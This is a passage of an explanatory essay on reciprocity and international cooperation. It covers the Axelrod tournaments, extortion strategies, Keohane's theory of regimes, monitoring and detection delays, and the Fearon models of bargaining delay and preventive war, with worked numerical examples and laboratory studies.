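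Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament. They point out that most sports tournaments count wins, and by that measure tit-for-tat came last, with no wins. The program with the most wins, twelve, averaged only 328 points. This objection seems weak for trade, where a government mostly wants to be prosperous, and stronger for military rivals, who have reason to care who is ahead.

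A stronger criticism is that tit-for-tat won because of the particular programs it met. One entry, Downing, estimated how much its opponent responded to its moves, but its initial estimate was that the opponent was unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat's replies happened to shift Downing's estimates in favor of cooperation, and tit-for-tat earned 597 points in the match. Six of the other seven nice programs earned between 158 and 309 against Downing. If tit-for-tat had earned 200, its overall average would have been about 478, and it would not have won.

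Rapoport and colleagues also tried every way of dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners going on to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these 756,756 tournaments, while an entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30 percent. The eight nice programs, those that never defect first, together won 99.7 percent, so the results support not defecting first much more strongly than they support tit-for-tat in particular.

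No strategy is permanently safe from invasion by others, as García and van Veelen argued in a 2018 paper, *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*. If everyone plays tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates does just as well, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. Defectors can then move in and exploit them. Tit-for-tat players can also invade a population of defectors, and the cluster they need may be very small. In Axelrod's example, with a δ of 0.9, only 5 percent of their dealings need to be with each other.

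Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies and sometimes try new ones. Many populations of 100 did poorly. Populations of 1,000 with plenty of new strategies reached the highest possible payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma he tried, because a varied mix of reciprocal strategies slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation. There are only about 200 states, and they differ enormously in size, so these results offer little reassurance about international politics.

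### Extortion and how to resist it

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered something that three decades of work on the game had missed. A player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a fixed relation between the two sides' long-run payoffs, whatever the other side does, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) explains. In particular, it can extort. An extortioner makes sure that its own average gain over mutual defection is a chosen multiple, χ, of the other side's gain:

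own average − P = χ × (other's average − P).

With the standard payoffs and χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the other side defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after mutual defection. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner averages about 3.73 points and the opponent about 1.91. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, so an opponent that tries to maximize its own score will end up cooperating every time. Tit-for-tat is the limiting case in which χ is 1 and the two sides gain equally.

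Extortion works badly against players who don't give in. Two extortioners cannot each gain three times as much as the other, so both end up with 1 point a round. The same happens when an extortioner meets tit-for-tat. This is one reason extortion does not take over evolving populations, a result that *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) reviews. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) proposes "unbending" strategies to counter extortion. When a player sticks to one of these, an extortioner that adjusts its behaviour to earn more can learn to treat that player more fairly.

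The outcome therefore depends heavily on which side adapts to the other. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they faced a machine, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given. People may yield more readily to a machine because there is no point in being angry with it or trying to teach it a lesson. Axelrod wrote in 1984 that the best reputation to have is that of a bully, but he thought it hard to acquire because a would-be bully must first get through many damaging fights.

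Strategies that control the other side's payoff can also support cooperation. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other side 3, and one side plays generous tit-for-tat, forgiving two defections in three. A very patient opponent averages 2 points by always cooperating (3 − 1) and 2 points by always defecting (2/3 of 3), so it gains nothing by defecting.

*Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses strategies of this kind to prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium in every two-player social dilemma, even with errors, if the future matters enough. This also holds when players respond to how someone has treated third parties. The proof shows only that such equilibria exist. An opponent facing these strategies neither gains nor loses by cheating, so it has no positive reason to cooperate.

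### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Tit-for-tat requires a state to know what counts as an equal response. This is easy in the game, because there is only one way to defect. Real concessions and injuries vary in size, which makes Keohane's distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity useful.

In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equivalent value, and each gives only if the other does. In diffuse reciprocity, a state behaves well towards a group and expects the group to do the same in return over time, without keeping an exact account with each member. Its behaviour depends on whether the group as a whole continues to work. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had contrasted economic exchange, where the parties specify what each will give, with the looser obligations of social life.

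Trade treaties have used both specific and diffuse reciprocity. Before 1923, the United States generally interpreted the most-favoured-nation clause, a promise to treat a partner as well as any other country, as conditional. If it cut a tariff for one country, another treaty partner could claim the same cut only by offering an equivalent concession. It then adopted the unconditional version, under which the partner gets the cut automatically. This version is closer to diffuse reciprocity and avoids separate bargaining over what each concession is worth.

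Those bargains are difficult because there is no agreed unit of value. Suppose one country cuts a tariff from 40 to 30 percent while another cuts its own from 10 to 5. The first has made the larger cut in percentage points, but the second has cut its tariff by half rather than a quarter and still has the more open market. Each can sincerely believe that it has given more. Governments also understand the political difficulty of their own concessions better than that of other governments' concessions, so their estimates are likely to be biased in their own favour.

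In security, states may not even agree on what to exchange. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a statement of basic principles in 1972 that called for restraint, but they disagreed about how much restraint each owed the other in the rest of the world, and détente broke down. Sometimes an equivalent response is unacceptable to one side. When Shiite militants hijacked an American airliner in June 1985, to use Keohane's example, many ethical doctrines would have forbidden the United States to seize innocent Shiites in return.

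Retaliation can turn into a feud even if nobody misreads a move, because the two sides may disagree about what counts as equal harm. Suppose each side feels the injuries it suffers as 20 percent worse than the other side believes them to be, and retaliates in what it considers equal measure. Each retaliation is then 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the tenth is about six times the original injury. Returning only nine-tenths of the harm, as Axelrod suggests, would not stop the escalation, since 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. To stop it, each side would have to return less than five-sixths of the harm it felt. Axelrod mentions blood feuds in Albania and the Middle East that have gone on for decades, until the original offence was lost in the past.

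Diffuse reciprocity avoids much of this accounting but is easier to exploit, because a state can benefit from the group's good conduct while contributing little. Keohane thinks specific reciprocity is appropriate where the sense of obligation is weak, as it usually is between states, and he looks to institutions for ways to combine the two.

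## How international institutions support reciprocity

A state that relies on reciprocity has to know what its partner owes, find out whether the partner has delivered, and retaliate if it has not. Keohane thought international institutions make all this easier, even though most cannot enforce anything. His main examples were economic regimes such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization.

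Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, uses the economics of market failure to explain why states need such regimes, even though it might seem simpler to make each agreement when the need arises than to negotiate a regime first. This field studies why people sometimes fail to make deals that would benefit all of them.

### Coase's argument in reverse

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that two parties can often settle a conflict efficiently by bargaining, whoever is legally liable. Keohane illustrates this with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The laundry could dry its washing indoors for $20,000, which is less than the soot costs it. If the law makes the factory liable, it will spend the $10,000. If the law allows the soot, the laundry can pay the factory, say, $15,000 to stop. Either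 way, the soot stops at the lowest cost, and the law affects only who pays.

States harmed by a neighbour's conduct usually have no legal claim against it. Coase's argument implies that they could still pay the neighbour to end any needlessly harmful conflict, but it assumes clear rules about liability, perfect information and costless bargaining, none of which exists in international politics. A lasting conflict between states is therefore not necessarily a sign that they have no common interest.

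Keohane argues that because none of the three conditions holds, states can gain from regimes that clarify what they owe one another, improve their information or make bargaining easier. If all three held, states could make every useful agreement on the spot and would have no use for regimes.

Regimes do least to establish legal liability, because sovereign states can override the obligations they have accepted. Keohane compares regimes to the informal understandings among a few large firms in the same industry. No court will enforce these understandings, but they help each firm predict what the others will do.

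### The cost of making agreements

Transaction costs are the costs of finding, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an agreement. A regime reduces them because its members settle general rules and procedures once, instead of reopening them for each new question. Keohane expects states to create a regime only if these savings exceed the cost of setting it up. Suppose a separate agreement costs a, the same agreement within a regime costs r, and the regime itself costs F. For n agreements, the regime is worthwhile if na > F + nr, or

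n > F/(a − r).

If setting up a regime takes 100 units of effort, and each agreement takes 12 units without the regime and 2 with it, the regime saves as much effort as it took to set up after ten agreements. Keohane therefore expects more demand for regimes where states have many closely connected issues to settle. He grants that these connections can also make a regime harder to negotiate, as in the law of the sea talks in the 1970s.

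The same reasoning helps explain why regimes can outlast the conditions that produced them. The United States led the creation of GATT and the International Monetary Fund after the Second World War, and oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in response to the oil crisis of 1973–74. Members cannot recover F once they have set up a regime. If the regime takes little to run, it may therefore be worth keeping for even one more agreement, even if it was only worth creating for more than ten. Members may keep a regime even if all of them would now prefer somewhat different rules.

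Regimes also make it easier to trade concessions on the issues they cover. GATT negotiators could exchange a cut in one tariff for a cut in another, and the same ministry at home often dealt with both. Linking a tariff to an energy agreement is harder, because one ministry has to give something up for another's benefit. Dividing issues among regimes can therefore make some useful bargains harder to reach.

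Bargaining can also be too easy. Suppose any two of three states can share $12 billion by making a trade deal that shuts out the third. If A and B take $6 billion each, C can offer B $7 billion to switch, and A can then offer C $6 billion to drop B. If making offers takes no effort, the bargaining can go on forever. GATT discouraged such deals by prohibiting most discriminatory trade arrangements and allowing members to retaliate against them.

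### A shared definition of cheating

Reciprocity can break down even if both sides intend to comply, because they may disagree about what compliance requires. The reported handshake deal between Washington and Moscow has this weakness, since each government can decide for itself what counts as "drastic". Keohane, following the political scientist Arthur Stein, argues that when states have reason to cheat, a regime must specify what counts as cheating.

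The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the fleets of the main naval powers from 1923, defined some obligations more clearly than others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, note that its drafters left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it hard to establish how far Japan had broken its promise not to fortify the Pacific islands it administered. The limits on ships were clearer, but states still violated them. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

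### How late detection makes cheating pay

The condition under which grim trigger deters cheating, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), assumes that the other side notices a violation before the next round. Suppose instead that cheating goes unseen for k rounds, counting the one in which it starts. The cheat then receives T in each of those rounds and P in every later round, for a total of

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

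Complying is still worth R/(1 − δ). It is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP, which gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the required δ rises with the delay as follows.

| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.71 |
| **3** | 0.79 |
| **5** | 0.87 |
| **10** | 0.93 |

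A government whose δ is 0.76 from one year to the next would keep an agreement if violations were detected after two years, but would break it if detection took three. Faster monitoring can therefore make an agreement viable without changing the payoffs or making either government more patient.

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation. If each round of cheating is detected with probability q, cooperation can be sustained under the standard payoffs when δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). When q is 0.1, cheating lasts ten rounds on average before the other side finds out, and the required δ is 0.91. This is slightly lower than the 0.93 required for a fixed delay of ten rounds, because a state that might be caught at once cannot count on the early gains from cheating.

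Some rules are much easier to monitor than others. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) cites Ronald Mitchell's study of treaties against oil pollution at sea, which found that compliance depended on the type of rule. New rules about the kinds of tanks ships could use greatly reduced deliberate discharges. An inspector can examine a tank in port, but there may be no witnesses when a crew pumps out oily water in mid-ocean.

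Detecting violations achieves little if other states don't respond. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty. Domestic politics also kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected, according to research by Robert Kaufman that Downs and colleagues cite.

States need information before they sign an agreement, too. Keohane borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a bad one $4,000, and half the cars are bad. A buyer will offer at most $7,000, the average value. An owner who wants $9,000 for a good car will keep it, although both sides would gain from a sale at $9,500. Similarly, a government that decides in secret may be unable to convince others that it intends to keep a promise, and so may miss agreements that would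 benefit everyone. Keohane thinks this gives open governments an advantage, even though their leaks and public disagreements can make them look unreliable.

### Linked issues

A regime can discourage cheating by linking issues. In Keohane's example, a government under pressure from its nut and bolt manufacturers considers an import quota that would violate GATT. It would gain from the quota if nuts and bolts were the only issue. But it also wants other members to open their markets to its semiconductors, and they may be less willing to do so if it breaks the rules. The more issues are linked, and the smaller each one is relative to the whole, the less a government can gain by cheating on any one of them.

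In the Falklands War of 1982, members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, joined Britain in imposing sanctions on Argentina. Lisa Martin found that they used the Community partly to ease fears that some members would profit from trade with Argentina while others gave it up. The Community's main effect, however, was to link the sanctions to members' contributions to its budget. Outside the Community, only Commonwealth countries and the United States gave Britain significant support, and the Americans waited until fighting had broken out.

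Martin also found that states cooperate more closely on sanctions when international organizations are involved. This could be because organizations get involved when states already agree. The Falklands case is stronger evidence that institutions help states cooperate, because it involved a particular bargain that would have been hard to arrange without one.

### Regular meetings and communication

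Regimes bring the same officials together repeatedly. Keohane thought the informal contacts that developed around GATT and the post-war monetary system were especially useful. Officials sometimes saw one another's supposedly confidential documents and learned how strongly other governments supported a policy, which formal statements often conceal.

Promises do not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once. If the game is repeated and the players value future payoffs enough (a high enough δ), talking can help them settle on cooperation instead of mutual defection.

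*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 180 people played against the language model GPT-5.2 and another 54 played against each other. Each person played seven repeated games with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, well above the 35 percent needed for cooperation to be sustainable under grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other side defects and never cooperating again. When people could not communicate with the model, both sides cooperated in 45.3 percent of rounds. When they could have one free-form conversation of up to three minutes before each game, the rate was 81.2 percent. It was 83.2 percent when they could talk before every round, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

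GPT-5.2 almost always started by cooperating whether or not it could chat, so the conversations mainly changed what people did. The group that could not chat played at a different university, which may explain some of the difference, though probably not most of it. Pairs of people who talked before every round both cooperated 69.0 percent of the time. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment between people, talking before the game raised cooperation by 53 percentage points, and further conversations helped more.

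These players had little at stake and could see every move. Governments have more to hide, and the political scientist Susan Strange observed that in the 1970s they kept promising cooperation in trade organizations while acting unilaterally at home. The participants in the 2026 experiment nearly always kept promises to cooperate, but when the other side defected, they carried out threats to punish only about half the time.

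### Who pays for punishment

Retaliation hurts the state that carries it out, so in a large group each state would prefer that another do it. Suppose a country's export subsidy costs each of nineteen trading partners $10 million a year, and any one of them could end it by imposing tariffs, at a cost to itself of $30 million a year. The subsidy costs the group $190 million a year, far more than the tariffs would. But a partner that acted alone would lose $30 million to save $10 million. Even a partner that lost $40 million from the subsidy would rather let someone else retaliate.

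Punishment is a public good: states benefit from it whether or not they help carry it out. Keohane noted in 1984 that GATT members had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without much effect. Downs and colleagues, writing soon after the World Trade Organization began work, reported that it made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. This stopped the accused country from vetoing its own punishment, but the country that retaliated still bore the cost.

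Rules can spread the burden of punishing a state among many others. The 1944 agreement that set up the International Monetary Fund allowed members to discriminate against a surplus country's exports if the Fund ran short of that country's currency and the country declined to supply more. Such a rule gives members a common target and makes their actions legitimate, but each member still has to decide whether to act.

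Reputation partly removes the need for deliberate punishment. A state with a record of cheating will find it harder to make advantageous agreements, because other states will be less willing to trust it out of concern for their own interests. Members of the International Energy Agency, for example, promised to share oil in an emergency, and Keohane thought a government would find it hard to break this promise without damaging its reputation.

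Keohane cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann, who pointed out that concern for reputation makes states obey rules only if their actions are not secret and others can still retaliate effectively. A state that its partners cannot do without may be able to cheat and still get good terms from them.

States within a regime can also practice diffuse reciprocity, helping one another without demanding an immediate equivalent. The oil-sharing agreement set out a formula in advance, when no member knew exactly how much it might have to give or receive. A country with oil to spare could therefore help one that was short without first negotiating what it would get back. Separate bargains would have been hard to arrange during a crisis.

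### The realist objection

Realists doubt that institutions make much difference. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that the most powerful states design them to preserve or increase their own power, so institutions mostly reflect how power is already distributed. He accepts that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he sees the alliance as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. In his view, the balance between the superpowers, not NATO itself, kept Europe stable.

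Mearsheimer also thinks that Keohane's theory concentrates too much on cheating and neglects relative gains, as Gowa had said of Axelrod's. A state may refuse an agreement because its partner would gain more, even if it fully trusts that partner to comply. He cites studies of global communications, trade barriers and American policy towards Japanese technology, which found that governments worried much less about cheating than about who would gain more. These governments were mostly allies with little reason to fear one another militarily.

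Keohane and Martin reply that if institutions had no effect, it would be hard to explain why governments put so much money and effort into them. Mearsheimer attributes this investment to American leaders' ideological dislike of realism, which Keohane and Martin find implausible given realism's influence on policy. The investment is good evidence that governments expect institutions to be useful, though they may be wrong.

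Keohane and Martin have a better argument from what happened after the Cold War. In 1990, Mearsheimer predicted that the European Community would probably weaken and that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat. Five years later, they pointed out that both were expanding. They claim only that, for a given balance of power, it matters whether the institution exists, not that NATO could have kept the peace under any balance of power. John Duffield, for instance, found that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces at stable levels that the distribution of power could not explain.

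Keohane and Martin acknowledge that evidence of this kind is hard to obtain, because institutions seldom change while everything else stays the same. They suggest looking for cases in which power shifted quickly but institutions did not. NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse is one such case, though an alliance can survive without having much influence on its members.

Some scholars argue that states care less about relative gains (who gains more) when the total gains are large or when more than two states are involved. Institutions can also provide information about how the gains are divided. Accurate information may reassure a state that gains are roughly equal over time, but it will confirm the fears of a state that is falling behind.

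Keohane also gives power a larger role than Mearsheimer's criticism suggests. He argues that strong states can restrict weaker ones' options before negotiations begin. A weak state may then join a regime because staying out would be even worse, although joining leaves it worse off than before its options were restricted. So voluntary membership does not show that a regime is fair.

### Compliance with shallow agreements

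Some legal scholars and political scientists, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, have been more optimistic than Keohane about compliance. They point out that states keep most of their treaties with little enforcement, and attribute most violations to vague terms, limited capacity or changed circumstances. In their view, states should treat violations mainly as problems to solve together.

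Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but question this explanation. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Similarly, states may comply with most of their treaties because they only sign ones that require little of them.

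Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how much it changes what states would have done without it. A deeper treaty offers larger benefits but an even larger temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger punishment. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent and a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, two rounds of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

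The grim-trigger condition also shows why a government's compliance with a shallow treaty is weak evidence that it would comply with a deeper one. Suppose the shallow treaty has an R of 1.5 and a T of 1.7, while P is still 1. The threshold is then 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, compared with 0.5 for the standard payoffs. If violations take two rounds to detect, a government with a δ of 0.6 will keep the shallow treaty, because 0.6² is 0.36, which is above 0.29. It would break an agreement with the standard payoffs, because 0.36 is below 0.5.

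Some arms treaties fit this account well. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1972. It froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, including those under construction, and let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. The second agreement, in 1979, required fewer launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also argue that most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In contrast, enforcement became stronger as European integration and world trade rules became more demanding.

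The treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. They eliminated intermediate-range missiles and made deep cuts in conventional forces and strategic weapons, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues partly concede this, but suggest that the treaties only look deep because the Soviet system was ending, so it is unclear what would have happened without them. Their argument is least convincing for the missile treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

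States can also accept disadvantages to comply with a rule without achieving much of its purpose. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States often persuaded exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily" because GATT restricted import quotas. According to Keohane, these arrangements took more negotiation than quotas, left more of the profits with foreigners and often had loopholes that let imports keep growing. The United States accepted these drawbacks to avoid openly breaking the rules, but it continued to protect its industries.

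## Why a longer future can make agreement harder

States have to settle on terms before they can comply or cheat. The Prisoner's Dilemma leaves this step out because it offers only one way to cooperate. A real treaty can take many forms, and states that would prefer any of them to no treaty may still disagree about which one to sign. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation therefore starts with a bargaining problem and becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only when there is a deal to enforce. When states give more weight to future payoffs (a higher δ), the deal is easier to enforce, but each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms.

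### Holding out for the better deal

In Fearon's model, two states go through both stages. They first bargain over two possible deals, one better for state A and the other better for state B. Each waits for the other to give in, and while they wait, both are worse off than they would be under either deal. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. When one state concedes, the two start a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the payoff for mutual cooperation and grim trigger deters cheating.

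A longer future widens the range of deals that states would keep. Suppose that T is 5 and P is 1, as before, but that a deal can divide 6 points a round in any way instead of giving each state 3. A state with a δ of 0.6 will keep a deal that gives it at least 2.6 points, so the two can only argue over shares between 2.6 and 3.4. At a δ of 0.9, a state will accept as little as 1.4, so they can argue over shares between 1.4 and 4.6. If δ is so low that no deal would last, they have no reason to bargain seriously.

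How long the states argue also depends on δ. Suppose that having no deal costs each state $5 billion a year, and that either deal would end that loss and also pay $1 billion a year to the state it favours. These figures are in the same proportions as one of Fearon's examples. If the states discount the future by 10 percent a year (a δ of about 0.9), the extra $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion today. Holding out for another year costs $5 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the other side is likely enough to concede. In equilibrium, the chance of that is just high enough to make each state indifferent between conceding and waiting. Each state then plans to hold out for two years on average, but the average delay is one year because the standoff ends when either gives in.

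At a discount rate of 1 percent, the extra money is worth $100 billion, while another year of waiting still costs $5 billion. Even a small chance that the other side will concede is then enough to justify waiting, so both sides hold out longer.

| δ (approximate) | Value today of winning the better deal | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| **0.90** | $10 billion | 1 year |
| **0.95** | $20 billion | 2 years |
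| **0.98** | $50 billion | 5 years |
| **0.99** | $100 billion | 10 years |

In general, if the deals differ by D a year, waiting costs the two states w₁ and w₂ a year, and r is the discount rate, the average delay is

D / [r(w₁ + w₂)].

States therefore settle sooner when they have less to gain from the better deal or lose more by waiting. These figures are for the least efficient equilibrium. In other equilibria, one side may concede immediately.

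A longer delay can waste the same share of a deal's value as a shorter one, because more patient states mind waiting less. In this example, the states lose about 9 percent of what an immediate agreement would have been worth, whatever δ is. But ten years of tariffs or arms racing is still much worse than one year for the people who live through it.

Fearon also considers states that do not know how much the other side loses by waiting. Suppose the annual loss could be anything from $1 billion to $2 billion, each state would get $1 billion a year more from its preferred deal than from the other, and δ is about 0.9. A state that loses $1.9 billion a year gives up after about six months, one that loses $1.5 billion after four years, and one that loses $1.1 billion after seventeen. By holding out longer, a state shows that it loses less by waiting. Here, too, halving the discount rate doubles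 the average delay.

The weakest assumption in Fearon's model is that only two deals are possible. States can usually split the difference, and in standard models with unlimited offers and full information, they agree at once, however patient they are. If they have private information, patience lengthens the delay in some equilibria and removes it in others. Fearon suggests that governments may find new offers difficult to make because each one requires a new consensus among ministries and interest groups at home. The danger his model identifies is therefore real, but patience alone does not necessarily lengthen delay.

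### Stalled trade rounds and arms talks

Trade negotiations often resemble a war of attrition. In the Kennedy Round of GATT talks, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American administration's authority to negotiate expired. Until then, the Americans had reason to wait for more concessions from the European Economic Community, and the other governments could hope that the Americans would concede more to avoid failure. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the Community let such deadlines pass three times, each waiting for the other to back down on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

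Fear of cheating seems to have mattered less in such talks. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little evidence that it hampered economic negotiations at the 1978 Bonn summit. But governments that expect an agreement to collapse are unlikely to negotiate seriously, so studies of actual negotiations leave out many cases in which enforcement was the main obstacle.

To reduce this bias, Fearon looked at American and Soviet arms control throughout the 1950s and 1960s, including years without serious talks. Monitoring clearly mattered. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected the Americans to use them for spying. Nikita Khrushchev told the diplomat Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 needed no inspectors, since each side could easily tell if the other resumed testing in the atmosphere.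 Once satellites could monitor missile deployments, negotiators could bargain over which missiles to count and how many to allow each side.

Fearon nevertheless doubts that monitoring was the main obstacle to agreement in the 1950s. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Dulles considered the arms race costly but expected the Soviets to give way first.

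Matthew Evangelista, who studied the same negotiations, thought most American officials were in Deadlock, meaning they preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. He argued that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not see the race as costly and could block concessions. Fearon replies that the Chiefs had no formal veto, though their testimony could turn Congress against a president. The memo is good evidence of Dulles's thinking, but it doesn't settle whether the government as a whole wanted an agreement on any realistic terms.

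### Testing the effect on negotiations

Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009), in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, studied how the shadow of the future affects states' decisions to bargain. They measured it indirectly, expecting a longer shadow between states that shared more memberships in international organizations, had faster economic growth and did not face an election soon. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, doubts that these measures isolate the shadow of the future. For instance, states that share many memberships may bargain more just because they have more business to settle.

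*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) takes a simpler approach, comparing a random sample of agreements on different issues by how long they were supposed to last. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. This supports Fearon's prediction, although negotiators may leave out end dates on subjects that would be slow to settle anyway. The two-month tariff suspension between China and the United States fits the pattern, since neither side would gain much by holding out for better terms that would lapse in January.

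### Promises that a rising state cannot make

A longer future can delay agreement, and if the balance of power is about to change, it can also make war rational for a state that expects to become weaker.

Lake and Wan (2025) describe an approach that explains war by starting from an ideal case, in which states bargain efficiently and never fight, and identifying what prevents it. They trace the approach to Coase, whose argument about costless bargaining also shaped Keohane's theory of regimes. Because war is costly, both sides should prefer some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute to fighting. They may still fail to agree because of a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a state's promise because it will later gain by breaking it. Powell (2006) connects such problems to large, rapid shifts in power. He also argues that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really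 commitment problems.

Fearon's 1995 model shows how this works. Suppose two states, one rising and one declining, dispute an oilfield that yields $1 billion a year. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but a 30 percent chance from next year on. War costs each side $200 million, and the winner keeps the whole field. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war.

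At a δ of 0.7, the field is worth $3.33 billion in total. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 percent of that minus the cost of the war, or $2.13 billion. If it waits, it can get at most the full $1 billion this year. From next year on, the rising state has to offer it only $240 million a year, which is what it could then expect from fighting in its weaker position. Those later payments are worth $560 million today, so peace is worth at most $1.56 billion to the declining state. It does better by fighting, even if the rising state offers it all of this year's oil.

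This war wastes $400 million that the two states could have shared. If the rising state could commit to paying $700 million every year, the declining state would have $2.33 billion and the rising state $1 billion. Both would be better off than with war, which gives the rising state only $0.8 billion. But by next year the rising state could expect $2.13 billion from fighting, so it would no longer settle for $300 million a year. The declining state can foresee this, and even if it kept everything the two would save by avoiding war later, peace would be worth only $1.84 billion to it.

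The result changes if the states care less about the future.

| Value to the declining state | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fighting now** | $0.80 billion | $2.13 billion |
| **Peace, with all of this year's oil** | $1.07 billion | $1.56 billion |

At a δ of 0.3, an offer of about $730 million this year is enough to keep the peace. In general, no offer can prevent war if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

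where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining state's cost of war as a fraction of one year's oil. Patience favours war because a state pays this cost once but loses part of the field's income every year if it waits.

With these numbers, war becomes the better choice when δ exceeds 0.5. By coincidence, that is also the lowest δ at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation with the standard payoffs. The same increase in δ could therefore make a tariff agreement possible and a war over the oilfield rational.

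Reciprocity cannot solve this problem, because the declining state's threat to retaliate weakens just when that state needs it. However, the model assumes that both sides know exactly when power will shift and by how much. Real governments can be wrong about both, and a war fought to avoid a decline that would never have come is a waste. Bismarck, who had earlier seen the logic of preventive war, later compared it to "suicide for fear of death".

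### A laboratory test of preventive war

Tingley tested this model on 72 students, using the same odds and costs as in the oilfield example. In each pair, one student proposed how to divide 1 point. The other could accept or force a lottery, which took 0.2 points from each student and gave the winner the whole point in that round and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30 to 70 percent after the first round. Half the students played with a 30 percent chance of another round, and half with a 70 percent chance. Each student played eleven others in turn and then repeated the cycle.

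In theory, the second student should accept a first offer of at least 0.73 points when the chance of another round is 30 percent and reject every first offer when that chance is 70 percent. The table shows the percentage of first offers that students actually rejected.

| | 30 percent chance of another round | 70 percent chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| **All offers, second cycle** | 51 | 63 |
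| **Offers of at least 0.7, first cycle** | 24 | 43 |
| **Offers of at least 0.7, second cycle** | 35 | 61 |

The difference for all offers could be due to chance, but the difference for generous offers in the second cycle almost certainly is not. Generous offers are the better test because students nearly always rejected offers below half a point, however long they expected to play.

The students' choices were still far from the model's predictions. In the second cycle, they accepted 39 percent of generous offers, although the model predicted they would reject all of them. When the future was short, proposers in that cycle offered only 0.63 points on average, less than the 0.73 they needed to offer, which helps explain why so many bargains failed. The experiment is good evidence that a longer future can increase conflict when power is shifting. We can learn little from it about how often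 governments go to war for this reason, because the students risked small sums and the game left out deaths, uncertainty about the shift and domestic politics.

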